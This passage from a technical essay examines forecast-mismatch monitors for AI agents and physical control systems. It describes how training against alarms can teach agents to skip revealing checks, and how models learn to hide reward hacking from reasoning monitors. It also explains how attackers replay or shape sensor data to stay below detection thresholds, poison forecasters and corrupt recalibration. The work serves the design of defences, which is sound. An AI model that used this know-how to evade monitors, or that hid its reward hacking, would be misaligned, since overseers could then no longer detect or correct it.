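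Hong's claim that periodic drift is undetectable is too broad. The experiments show that several common detectors can miss a small, slow oscillation in a robot's readings, but the experiments covered only one frequency. The reported detection rates near zero are also hard to reconcile with the false alarms on Walker2d, which should have continued during periodic drift.

### Failure before detection

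Hopper often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At a steady drift of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector went off. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data to raise an alarm. Only very strong drift produced an alarm before the fall. Walker2d had the same problem to a lesser extent, while HalfCheetah and Ant did not fall.

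Hopper fell in more than 99% of runs at nearly all the drift intensities tested, but it also fell in about half of its runs with almost no drift, so drift did not cause every fall. Because Hopper falls so easily, these results may overstate the problem for sturdier robots.

Better forecasts alone wouldn't solve this, because the detectors also need time to detect a failure. The variance detector uses a window of 50 steps, twice as long as Hopper stayed upright. A shorter window would allow earlier detection but cause more false alarms. CURA has a similar weakness, because its running sum can miss failures that end a task quickly.

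Hong recommends monitoring fragile robots from outside. For Hopper, a limit on its body angle might also help, because the drift affected only velocity readings. But the limit would have to trigger while the robot could still recover its balance.

### How an agent influences its own surprise

An agent's actions determine what it observes, so it can lower its surprise score by choosing predictable situations. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme version called the dark room problem. If organisms acted only to minimise surprise, they would have no reason to leave a dark, empty room, because outside they would be surprised more. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) defines a dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest possible entropy, or are as predictable as possible.

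Minimising surprise can also lead to useful behaviour. *SMiRL* (2019) trained agents by rewarding them for reaching states similar to those they had already experienced. In an unstable environment, an agent has to learn skills to keep its states familiar. The behaviour it learns therefore depends on whether it can find a situation where little changes and it can stop working.

Developers give an agent an incentive to skip checks that could reveal its mistakes if they penalise halts in training or choose agent versions that halt less often. The mismatch rule doesn't create this incentive if it only halts the agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reporting a finished task and loses 5 points for a halt. Listing the files after each task reveals a mistake 10% of the time and causes a halt. An agent that lists the files earns an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points per task. An agent that skips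 the listing earns 1 point every time if the grader accepts its report without checking. Training would then favour skipping the listing, which is the only observation that could reveal the mistake.

Penalizing halts can also make forecasts vague if the same training updates the forecaster. A forecast that "the command will produce a reply" is almost always right, so it avoids a halt whether the command deletes 12 files or 12,000. Scoring the forecasts separately with a proper scoring rule would discourage this, but the penalty for halts would still favor vague forecasts. It is safer to train the forecaster separately and leave it unchanged while the agent learns.

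*VAGEN* (2025) provides some evidence that training can produce vague answers. It rewarded agents in simulated games and robot tasks for describing what they saw and predicting what would happen next, with a language model comparing their answers to the true states. The full method raised the agents' overall score from 0.76 to 0.82, but some agents learned generic answers that satisfied the judge but said little about the particular situation. This happened even though the agents were rewarded for accurate predictions. A penalty for halts doesn't reward accuracy, so it could give agents a stronger incentive to be vague.

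Rising task scores do not show that an agent's forecasts are accurate. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* trained agents to predict observations taken from the wrong steps. Their forecasts were 15% to 62% less accurate than those of agents trained on the correct observations, yet they still did substantially better at their tasks than the untrained model. Developers therefore have to test the forecasts directly, including whether they reveal faults.

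### Should developers train on the alarms?

Penalising alarms can reduce them either because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because it makes mistakes that the monitor misses. A developer who only counts alarms cannot tell which has happened. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews studies in which models learned to evade monitors that formed part of their reward, sometimes while continuing the unwanted behaviour.

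Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, not part of any production model, put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The terms the model used when discussing reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading, became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

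If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where training did not use the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which supports the view that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. Written reasoning is not a forecast, so the comparison with the mismatch rule is indirect. But penalizing halts would also penalize a visible sign of trouble, which the agent might learn to remove.

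The opposing argument is that developers need feedback to improve an agent, and an alarm that nobody learns from will keep recurring. Training can also make bad behaviour easier to detect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Further training, meant to make the reasoning more informative, raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of honest solutions. A more constrained version of the training kept false alarms rare and raised the share of problems solved without cheating from 11.2% to 48.6%.

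This result weakens the argument against using any training that involves monitoring. It doesn't support penalising alarms, because the successful training aimed to make the reasoning reveal more. The result is also less informative about ordinary agents, because the repaired model had been deliberately taught to evade its monitor.

Developers can learn from alarms without making them part of the reward by investigating the cause of a halt, creating training tasks that address it, and testing the agent on cases it has not seen. Anthropic took a similar approach to the biased reasoning in its security incidents. Adding alignment training tasks reduced such reasoning on a separate test, although the company could not identify a single cause of the original problem.

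Even with this approach, developers who repeatedly change the agent until the alarms stop may select a version that merely avoids the alarms. They should therefore reserve a second monitor, or a set of known faults, for the final test.

### Checking goals, plans and effects

These failures need checks that don't depend on the agent being surprised:

| Failure | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
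| The agent expects the harm | Its goal and its next action | Block an upload of malicious software before it runs |
| Plan and forecast share a false belief | The plan's assumptions | Compare the target with a list of authorised systems |
| The agent cannot observe the harm | The effects, using an independent source | Compare a ship's GPS position with Loran-C and the water depth |
| The change is too slow | The total effect since a fixed starting point | Compare a sensor with a calibrated reference |
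| The harm comes too quickly | The next action | Require approval before a large payment |

A check on actions has to recognise what is unacceptable, so someone must list the dangers in advance. The mismatch rule's main attraction is that it needs no such list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such check, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

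Anthropic also tested its monitors on the earlier security incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The security classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers in its coding agent's automatic mode would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests after it knew what had gone wrong, so they don't show how well the same checks would detect a new kind of attack.

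## Attackers who keep their interference within the forecast

An attacker who can alter an agent's observations can try to make them match the forecast. The Stuxnet worm hid in a similar way when it sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts that the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack. It then replayed them in a loop to the alarm software and the control room while it ran the centrifuges fast enough to destroy them. Interference is called stealthy when the attacker shapes it to keep the detector's score below the threshold, which accidental drift does only by chance.

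### When no detector can beat guessing

Suppose a valve is open a third of the time and closed two thirds of the time. An attacker reports every open valve as closed, and reports a closed valve as open half the time:

| True state | Reported open | Reported closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 1/3 |
| Closed | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The totals are the same as for an honest sensor, although only one report in three is true. A monitor that receives only these reports cannot do better than chance. If it raises an alarm on 5% of honest records, it will also do so on 5% of false ones, whatever algorithm it uses.

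This example comes from Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, who also calculate what hiding costs the attacker. Their agent chooses an action after each report and earns an average of 1 when the reports are honest. An attacker who doesn't care about detection can reverse every report and reduce this to 0. The hidden attacker has to leave some reports true, so the agent still earns 1/6. (These figures would follow if the right action earned 2 with the valve open and 0.5 with it closed, and a wrong action earned nothing.)

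Most interference changes the distribution of observations at least slightly. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the change by the KL divergence between the agent's normal record of a run and its record under attack. They define an ε-illusory attack as one that does the most damage possible while keeping this divergence at or below ε. The attack is perfect if ε is 0. For a detector with a false-alarm rate of α, hypothesis testing limits the share q of attacked runs that it can detect:

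```
α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε
```

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limits are:

| Divergence over the run, ε | Most attacked runs any detector can catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 1 | 71% |

The divergence usually grows with the length of the run. If each step adds 0.001, the total is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 1,000, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden for longer has to interfere less at each step.

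Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on four simulated control tasks. The agent had a learned detector with a CUSUM alarm, set to a false-alarm rate of 3%. The detector caught older kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught those designed to limit the divergence, though these also did less damage. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks easily spotted the older attacks. They found the newer ones about as suspicious as normal runs, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

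The limit is strict only if the false observations match all the data available to the monitor. If the agent sends water through the valve and a trusted flow meter shows none, the meter reading exposes the false report. The attacker in these experiments also had an accurate model of the system, which real attackers may lack.

### How much harm fits below the threshold

A designer who can't detect every attack can still try to limit what an undetected one can do. Urbina and colleagues based their evaluation on this idea. They assume an attacker who knows the forecasting model, the statistical test and the threshold. If the designer lowers the threshold, the attacker interferes less and still isn't caught. Every detector therefore has a detection rate of zero, so the usual comparison of detections with false alarms can't show which detector is better.

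Their replacement has two parts: the greatest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, and the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

They applied the measure to the small water treatment plant on which they had compared the two kinds of test. In one stage, a controller starts an acid pump when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops it below 6.95. If the pH falls below 5, the acid damages the filter membranes, pipes and sensors. A crude attack reported a falsely high pH so that the pump kept running. Both a single-step test and a cumulative one detected it, but this result alone did not show that the monitor worked.

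The attacker who adapted to the monitor did much better. With a linear forecasting model, this attacker needed less than three minutes to push the pH below 5 without an alarm. With the most detailed nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes. The better forecast delayed the attacker, but no model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

In a second stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker has to hide a difference of 0.3 metres. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-step test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test prevented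 a spill while averaging 170 minutes between false alarms, though that average is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

### Why a running sum leaves less room

A single-step test lets an attacker use the full threshold at every step, whereas CUSUM lets the attacker use its threshold only once. After that, any step that adds more than the allowance pushes the sum past the threshold.

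The delivery robot from earlier shows the difference. It had a single-step threshold of 2 cm, or a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 cm and a threshold of 3 cm. Suppose that each forecast starts from the last reported position and is otherwise perfect. The table shows how far the reported position could then drift from the true one without an alarm:

| Moves | Single-step threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
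| 1 | 2 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 2 | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 10 | 20 cm | 8 cm |
| 100 | 200 cm | 53 cm |

The single-step test is tighter than CUSUM only for the first move, which is another reason to run both tests together. Over a long run, the drift an attacker can cause under CUSUM depends almost entirely on the allowance. A more accurate forecast permits a smaller allowance, which reduces the harm an attacker can hide.

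The system under attack also affects whether the hidden harm keeps growing. Suppose undetected interference can push a machine 0.5 cm off course at each step. If the machine naturally loses a tenth of its displacement per step, the total never exceeds 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 cm, but if the displacement doesn't fade, it can grow without limit.

Control engineers calculate such limits for whole systems. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023), Escudero, Chong and colleagues calculate an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every state an undetected sensor attack can produce. This set is bounded if the system and its controller are stable together. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2018) also redesigns the controller and monitor to shrink the ellipsoid.

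These bounds assume an attacker who never raises an alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also considers one who raises alarms only as often as ordinary noise does. No outer bound exists for this attacker, because a score above the threshold can be as large as the attacker likes. Under the mismatch rule, the first alarm would halt the agent, and the attacker could continue only if an operator mistook the halt for a false alarm and restarted the agent. Operators are likely to make this mistake when most alarms are false.

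### Blind spots in detectors that test well

Detectors that catch random faults may still miss a coordinated change. Suppose a monitor checks only the total amount of water in two identical tanks, and the level in tank A controls a pump. If an attacker adds 10 cm to the reading for A and subtracts 10 cm from the reading for B, the total doesn't change, but the pump responds to a false level. Random faults rarely cancel like this, so the monitor would do well in a test that uses only random faults.

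*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) scores each group of sensors by the least evidence the detector must receive per unit of harm. In the tank example the score is 0. Adding a trusted gauge to tank A, typically accurate to 2 cm, would raise the score to 0.5 per centimetre, because a reading falsified by 10 cm would then produce an error of five times the normal spread.

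On data from a hydraulic test rig, one detector flagged 82.8% of random faults in single sensors. Yet for 64.7% of the pairs of task and sensor group examined, an attacker who controlled the group could make small harmful changes with almost no effect on the detector. A detector that used all 85 measured features instead of 8 combinations of them had no such blind spots.

The score is useful for deciding what to check first. In ten checks, it led to a median of four confirmed failures, compared with none for a random order. Ranking sensor groups by how strongly they affect the task also found four, so the score's main benefit is showing which changes the detector can't pick up.

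### False images and unchecked inputs

Interference can also go undetected when the forecasts are learned and predict camera images. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the surprise score of LeWorldModel, a world model that forecasts encoded images, on a simulated task of pushing a block to a target. They altered images too slightly for a person to notice. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the score caught every clip in which they altered one frame, but only 42% to 59% of clips in which they altered all the frames consistently. The attacker had full access to the image encoder but did not try to lower the surprise score, so an attacker who did might be caught less often.

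The score detected nothing when the attacker altered the picture of the goal, because the agent plans its actions to match this picture but never forecasts it. The altered picture reduced the agent's success rate from 87% to 32%. A software agent has many inputs that it uses but never forecasts, including its instructions and any documents it receives at the start, and the mismatch rule can't protect them.

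LGWM, the model that checks screen transitions, may have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues have not measured how hard it is to fool, so its high accuracy on simulated hijacks doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

### Influencing the forecast

An attacker can also try to change the forecast rather than match it. A forecaster for web pages usually reads the current page, which an outsider may have written. If the attacker writes on that page that the next step requires a password, the forecaster may predict a login screen, and a fake login screen will then match the forecast. The agent and its monitor fail together because both have read the same text.

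Attackers can also tamper with a forecaster before anyone uses it. *When the World Lies* (2026) compared seven clean world models with four that had been tampered with during training. Three of those four fell within the normal range on every standard check, including one-step forecast error, while the fourth was clearly abnormal. Forecasts several steps ahead were a more sensitive check. So a developer who downloads a forecaster can't establish that it is safe just by measuring its accuracy on ordinary data.

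An attacker can also corrupt the runs used to recalibrate the threshold. In the earlier conformal example, the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate was the 90th smallest of the maximum scores from 99 sound runs. An attacker who can add extreme scores to nine of these runs can raise the threshold no higher than the largest score among the other 90. With ten runs, the attacker can raise it to any value. A stricter limit on false alarms makes the threshold easier to corrupt. At 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and five runs are enough.

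A forecaster that keeps learning from its own observations has a similar weakness. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in observations can persist through later updates to the model. Designers can reduce this risk by updating the model and threshold only with runs that someone has independently checked. They should also keep a set of old, trusted runs and known faults, and test every update on them.

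### Halting the agent on purpose

An attacker may also want the agent to stop. If the agent stops whenever its forecast fails, anyone who can show it something unexpected can block its work, a denial-of-service attack. This can be much easier than keeping interference within the forecast, because the unexpected content doesn't have to be harmful. LGWM's score barely distinguished hijacked screens from harmless unexpected ones, so an odd pop-up could halt an agent that used the score alone.

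Surprises planted on a small share of pages can stop many runs, just as rare false alarms can. If an agent visits 100 pages per run and one page in 500 contains something designed to halt it, the attacker stops about 18% of runs.

Repeated halts can also make a later attack easier to hide, because an operator tired of false alarms may make the monitor less sensitive. If the system recalibrates itself after halts that operators dismiss, this may happen without the operator choosing it. Thresholds should therefore not rise automatically after a burst of alarms, and the operator should investigate whether the alarms share a source. If they all come from one website, blocking it may let the agent resume work without making the monitor less sensitive elsewhere.

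The halt must also be safe when the alarm is false, since an attacker may choose when the halt happens. Urbina and colleagues consider automatic responses to alarms one of the biggest open problems. They argue that a response should be judged by the harm it does after a false alarm, and should never drive the system into an unsafe state.

### Evidence the attacker doesn't control

An independent sensor helps because the attacker has to falsify it too. Urbina and colleagues tested this on data from a large working water facility in the United States, where some pairs of signals almost always moved together. If the attacker controlled only one signal in a pair, a model that used both left less room for undetected changes than a model of one. In the crop-yield data that Chebolu and colleagues studied, six of the 31 possible groups of compromised sources had harmful blind spots. Checking fertilizer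 use directly reduced this to two, and also checking planted area reduced it to zero.

Two sensors that send their readings through the same compromised computer are not independent. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues therefore ask designers to state which components they must trust for detection to work (*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, 2016). If the attacker controls every sensor and actuator, the readings can match the forecast perfectly while the real system does something else.

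Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend better protection of observation channels. Encryption can stop an outsider from changing readings on their way to the agent, but it doesn't help if the sensor is compromised or an authorised person sends false data.

### A forecast the attacker cannot influence

Even if the monitor stores each forecast before the observation arrives and keeps it where the agent can't edit it, an attacker can still influence the forecast before it is stored. To prevent that, the forecaster must use only trusted inputs, such as the user's request, the chosen action and records that outsiders can't change.

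For the delivery robot, this could mean forecasting its position from a trusted starting point and trusted wheel counters. If the errors of 0.3 cm per move are independent and equally likely in either direction, they mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 3 cm after 100 moves. The hidden drift of 53 cm would then be obvious. A constant bias in the wheels would reduce this advantage, because those errors would add up.

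This protection limits forecasts more for software agents, because a forecaster that isn't allowed to read a web page can't predict much about what a button on it will do. It may still be able to forecast a few important facts, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. A designer could use that narrow forecast to decide when to halt the agent, and use a more detailed forecast, made by reading the page, as an additional source of alarms.

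### Random test signals

Replayed observations can match a forecast because they come from normal operation. A controller can expose them by adding a small secret signal to its actions and checking that the signal appears in the observations. Suppose the delivery robot tosses a coin before every move, then travels 1 cm farther than planned on heads and 1 cm less on tails. A recording from yesterday reflects yesterday's tosses, so it has a one in two chance of matching any one of today's tosses and about a one in a million chance of matching 20 in a row.

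This gets around the earlier limit on detection because the false observations now have to fit a signal that the attacker doesn't know. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, in linear systems with suitable noise, the additional distortion that malicious sensors can cause without being detected has a long-run average power of zero, even if every sensor is malicious. The result requires honest actuators and an accurate model of the system, and it doesn't rule out temporary distortions.

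Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, combined a test signal with a learned forecast of camera images. Their simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting a moving human arm, while an attacker replaced the live video with a recording. They ran 30 trials in each condition:

| Result | Without the protection | With the protection |
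|---|---|---|
| Replays detected after they began | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Normal runs flagged | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Replays in which the robot came within 3 cm of the person | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The protection is the test signal in the first two rows and an automatic stop in the last, where the signal was present in both conditions. The last row provides some of the most direct evidence that halting on a failed forecast can prevent harm, although only in simulation.

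The results also show that the system isn't ready for a real workplace. It flagged a fifth of the 30 normal runs, and with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The median detection delay was 1.23 seconds, about three times as long as the arm in the earlier braking example would take to hit someone. The forecast also starts from the received image, which may already be false. The test signal can still expose a recording, but an attacker who sees the robot's real movements could include the response to the signal in the false images. The experiments did not cover such an attacker.

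Test signals also make the agent worse at its job. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) treats the signal as a disturbance that inevitably reduces performance. *DynaMark* (2025) notes that most methods assume linear systems with bell-curve noise and keep the signal's strength fixed, even when conditions change. Parameshwaran and colleagues instead adjust the strength during the run.

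A software agent could use a similar test by creating an empty file with a random name and checking that the name appears in the next folder listing. An old or replayed listing wouldn't contain the name. An attacker who controls the listing program could read the name and add it to a false listing, so the test works only against attackers who can't see what the agent has just done.

### Limits that need no detection

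Some protections work even if the monitor detects none of the attacker's interference. A timer that limits how long the acid pump can run each hour also limits the damage, whatever the pH sensor reads. The timer must be outside the attacker's control and allow enough time for normal dosing.

The design of the controller can also limit harm. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attacker interfering with the equipment that regulates a power grid's frequency. A proportional controller, which responds only to the present error, allowed a lasting deviation in frequency. Adding an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, eventually brought the frequency back to normal. The temporary deviation could still be large enough to damage generators, and the integral term gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings.

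Escudero and colleagues check the controller's commands instead of the sensor readings. They calculate the range of commands the controller can issue while an undetected attack keeps the system within safe limits. A command outside this range means the attack is pushing the system towards danger. They tested the method on a simulated system of three water tanks. The check can work even if the sensor readings are false, but it requires an accurate model of the system and commands that the attacker can't alter on their way to the monitor.

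A quota is the simplest limit for an agent that manages files. If the operating system allows 50 deletions a day without approval, no false listing or manipulated forecast can make the agent delete 12,000 files. The quota also blocks large deletions the user wants, so it works best for actions the agent rarely needs to do in bulk.

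## Model predictive shielding: checking for a way back before acting

Model predictive shielding forecasts the consequences of each action to decide whether to allow it, whereas a deletion quota blocks actions without a forecast. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy, a simple controller for bringing the system to a safe state. If the backup policy reaches a safe state in the simulation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead.

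Osbert Bastani proposed the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* for robots that follow known, deterministic laws of motion. The designer has to specify which states are unsafe, such as every position where a car touches an obstacle. The designer also needs a set of invariant states, where the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a car parked with its brakes on. A state is recoverable if the backup policy gets from it to an invariant state within N steps without passing through an unsafe one.

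```
choose_action(x):
    a = action the learned policy proposes in state x
    x_next = model's forecast of the state after a
    if recoverable(x_next):
        carry out a
    else:
        carry out the backup policy's action

recoverable(x):
    repeat N times:
        if x is invariant: return yes
        if x is unsafe:    return no
        x = model's forecast of the state after the backup policy's action
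    return no
```

Unlike a halt, an override lasts only as long as it has to. If the backup policy slows a running robot, the learned policy can take over again before the robot stops. The check simulates up to N steps for every real one. If the check doesn't finish in time, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable, which may slow the robot but doesn't endanger it.

### Why the system stays recoverable

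If the model is right and the system starts in a recoverable state, every later state is recoverable too. The proof is by induction. Suppose the present state is recoverable. There are two cases:

- If the shield allows the proposed action, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable.
- If the shield rejects the action, the backup policy takes one step. The present state is recoverable, so the backup policy has a safe path from it to an invariant state. The next state lies on that path, with one step fewer to go. If the present state is already invariant, the backup policy keeps the system among the invariant states.

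Either way, the next state is recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe. The proof holds for any learned policy, even an untested neural network or one that chooses its actions at random. But both cases depend on the real system doing what the model forecasts.

The idea of switching to a trusted controller is older. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) describes the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which lets an untrusted controller run the system inside a region where a simpler controller is known to be safe, and switches to the simpler one near the edge. Engineers have to calculate that region in advance, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Proving the learned policy itself safe is no easier. For a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, a proof covering 25 steps took about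 24 minutes, and Bastani, Li and Xu estimate that 200 steps would take over 10³⁰ years. Model predictive shielding avoids both calculations by checking only the state the system is about to enter.

Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move right without letting its pole tilt more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without the shield, so the shield only reduced the distance travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one was always safe. The backup policy also had to be good at recovering. When it could only hold an almost balanced pole steady, the shield hardly let the cart move.

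### The same shield on dry road and on ice

A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 10 m/s on a dry road, where it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m. If ice halves that deceleration, it needs 20 m.

Suppose a stalled truck blocks the road, and the car's learned policy keeps proposing to drive on at 10 m/s. The shield checks every 0.1 seconds, so the car covers 1 m between checks. Using the dry-road model, the shield allows each step that leaves at least 10 m between the car and the truck. On a dry road, the car then stops just short of the truck.

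On ice, the last point from which the car can stop is 20 m from the truck. The shield still uses the dry-road model, so it allows ten more steps and starts braking at 10 m. The car hits the truck at about 7 m/s. The shield made every check correctly, but with a model that was wrong about the road. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, warns more generally that a shield will not prevent the system from reaching a dangerous state if the model wrongly treats that state as harmless.

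### How a shield and the mismatch rule combine

The shield relies on the model without testing it. The mismatch rule tests the model, but only after an action has had its effect. Each therefore covers a gap in the other:

| Situation | Shield | Mismatch rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model correctly forecasts that an action leaves no way back | Blocks the action | Would raise no alarm, because the forecast would come true |
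| The model wrongly forecasts a way back | Allows the action | Raises an alarm once an observation contradicts the model |
| The model is wrong, and one action does all the harm | Allows the action | Raises an alarm too late |
| The action does harm that the designer didn't list as unsafe, and the model forecasts it correctly | Allows the action | Raises no alarm |

The shield is especially useful when an agent expects to do harm, but someone has to list the unsafe states in advance.

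The icy road shows why the combination can still fail. While the car drives at a steady speed, the dry-road model forecasts its position correctly, so the surprise score stays low. The forecast first fails when the car brakes. The model forecasts a drop from 10 to 9.5 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds, but the car slows only to 9.75 m/s. The mismatch rule can now detect that the model is wrong, but the car is about 9 m from the truck and needs 19 m to stop. The shield had certified the backup policy using the same model, so the failed forecast also invalidates that certification. Halting the learned policy doesn't help either, because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

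The car could test the model earlier by braking hard for 0.1 seconds when it is 30 m from the truck. It would then be 29 m away, moving at 9.75 m/s, and would need 19 m to stop on ice. If the monitor detected the error at once, the car could stop with about 10 m to spare. These tests help only if the designer knows which part of the model to test, and they slightly disturb normal operation, as do the secret signals used to detect replayed sensor readings.

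After an alarm, the shield could repeat its check with a more pessimistic model. The result would be only as reliable as that model's assumption about what had changed. If this check finds no way back, the system needs a default action, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives braking and landing as examples. The best default depends on the system, and it may have to work without a trustworthy forecast.

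For an agent that manages files, a way back could be a backup copy. Before a deletion, the shield would forecast which files the command will remove and check that the agent can restore them. If the shield forecasts 12 deletions and checks for copies of only those 12 files, the command could still permanently delete thousands of others when the forecast is wrong. Requiring a copy of the whole folder would let the agent restore any file in that folder, even after a wrong forecast.

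### Safety margins

Copying the whole folder is a safety margin, because it keeps the way back open even when the forecast is somewhat wrong. For the car, the designer can create a margin by assuming weaker brakes than it has on a dry road. The table shows what happens at 10 m/s:

| Braking the shield assumes | Distance at which it brakes | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Ice (2.5 m/s²) | Smoother ice (1 m/s²) |
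|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | Stops just in time | Hits at 7.1 m/s | Hits at 8.9 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | Stops with 2.5 m to spare | Hits at 6.1 m/s | Hits at 8.7 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | Stops with 10 m to spare | Stops just in time | Hits at 7.7 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m | Stops with 40 m to spare | Stops with 30 m to spare | Stops just in time |

No practical margin covers every possible error. A car that always kept 50 m from obstacles would be useless in a city. The overview of shields describes a simulation of a delivery drone in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk of a collision made the drone fly all the way round a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it take a shorter path between buildings and receive a higher reward.

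The designer can match the margin to the mismatch rule's threshold. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the car's speed differs from the forecast by more than 0.1 m/s after 0.1 seconds of hard braking. It then misses any loss of braking that leaves at least 4 m/s² of deceleration. A shield that assumes 4 m/s² covers all these missed losses by keeping an extra 2.5 m of distance. Larger losses trigger the alarm, but the alarm is useful only if the car tests its brakes early enough.

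### Margins for random disturbances

A single simulation is unreliable because wind, uneven ground and sensor noise could make the next attempt go differently. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate the backup controller many times with random disturbances. They draw a box around all the simulated states at each future step, and the boxes form a tube around the planned path. The shield counts a state as recoverable only if the whole tube avoids unsafe states and ends inside the invariant set.

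The experiments covered the cart and pole and two simulated vehicles that had to avoid obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each experiment. The unshielded policy was often unsafe, and the original shield, which has no margin for disturbances, was only slightly better. The version with tubes was safe in every run. It reduced performance most on the hardest task, where the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20%.

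These results support using margins, but they don't confirm the method's theoretical guarantee. Calculating tubes at every step was too slow, so Li and Bastani calculated them once from a single starting state and reused them. They also estimated the invariant set by sampling. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee.

Bastani and colleagues later found a faster check that doesn't need tubes. The shield simulates the proposed action and the recovery K times with random disturbances, and allows the action only if every simulation reaches safety. If the true probability of failure is at least ε, the probability that all K simulations succeed is at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. To keep this below δ, the shield needs

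```
K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))
```

With ε and δ both at 5%, K is 59. (The paper gives both values as 0.95, but its 59 samples match 0.05.) The faster method makes strict limits more practical:

| Limit for both ε and δ | Time per step with tubes | Time per step with direct simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 s | 0.15 s |
| 5% | 56.9 s | 0.39 s |
| 1% | 1,958 s | 3.03 s |

A 5% limit for each step guarantees very little over a whole run. To keep the totals for ε and δ at 5% each over 200 steps, a designer could divide each total equally among the steps, which leaves 0.025% per step. The shield would then need about 33,000 simulations at every step. At the speed in the table, each decision would take over three minutes.

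Risk can also accumulate when a shield considers only future risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that limits the probability of an accident over the next few steps. After each risky action that ends well, the shield allows another because the agent could still behave safely from then on. The total probability of an accident can therefore exceed the intended limit.

The shielded policies were safe in every experimental run, so the true risks were probably far below the 5% limit. Some of that safety came from standing still. A simulated bicycle had to pass two obstacles, and in about half the runs the shield stopped it and it made no further progress. When the obstacles were four times as large, the shield almost always used the controller that holds the bicycle still.

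Random simulations also cover only the disturbances the designer put into the model. If the designer left out ice, all 33,000 simulated cars will stop in time even when the real road is icy.

### Learning the model during shielding

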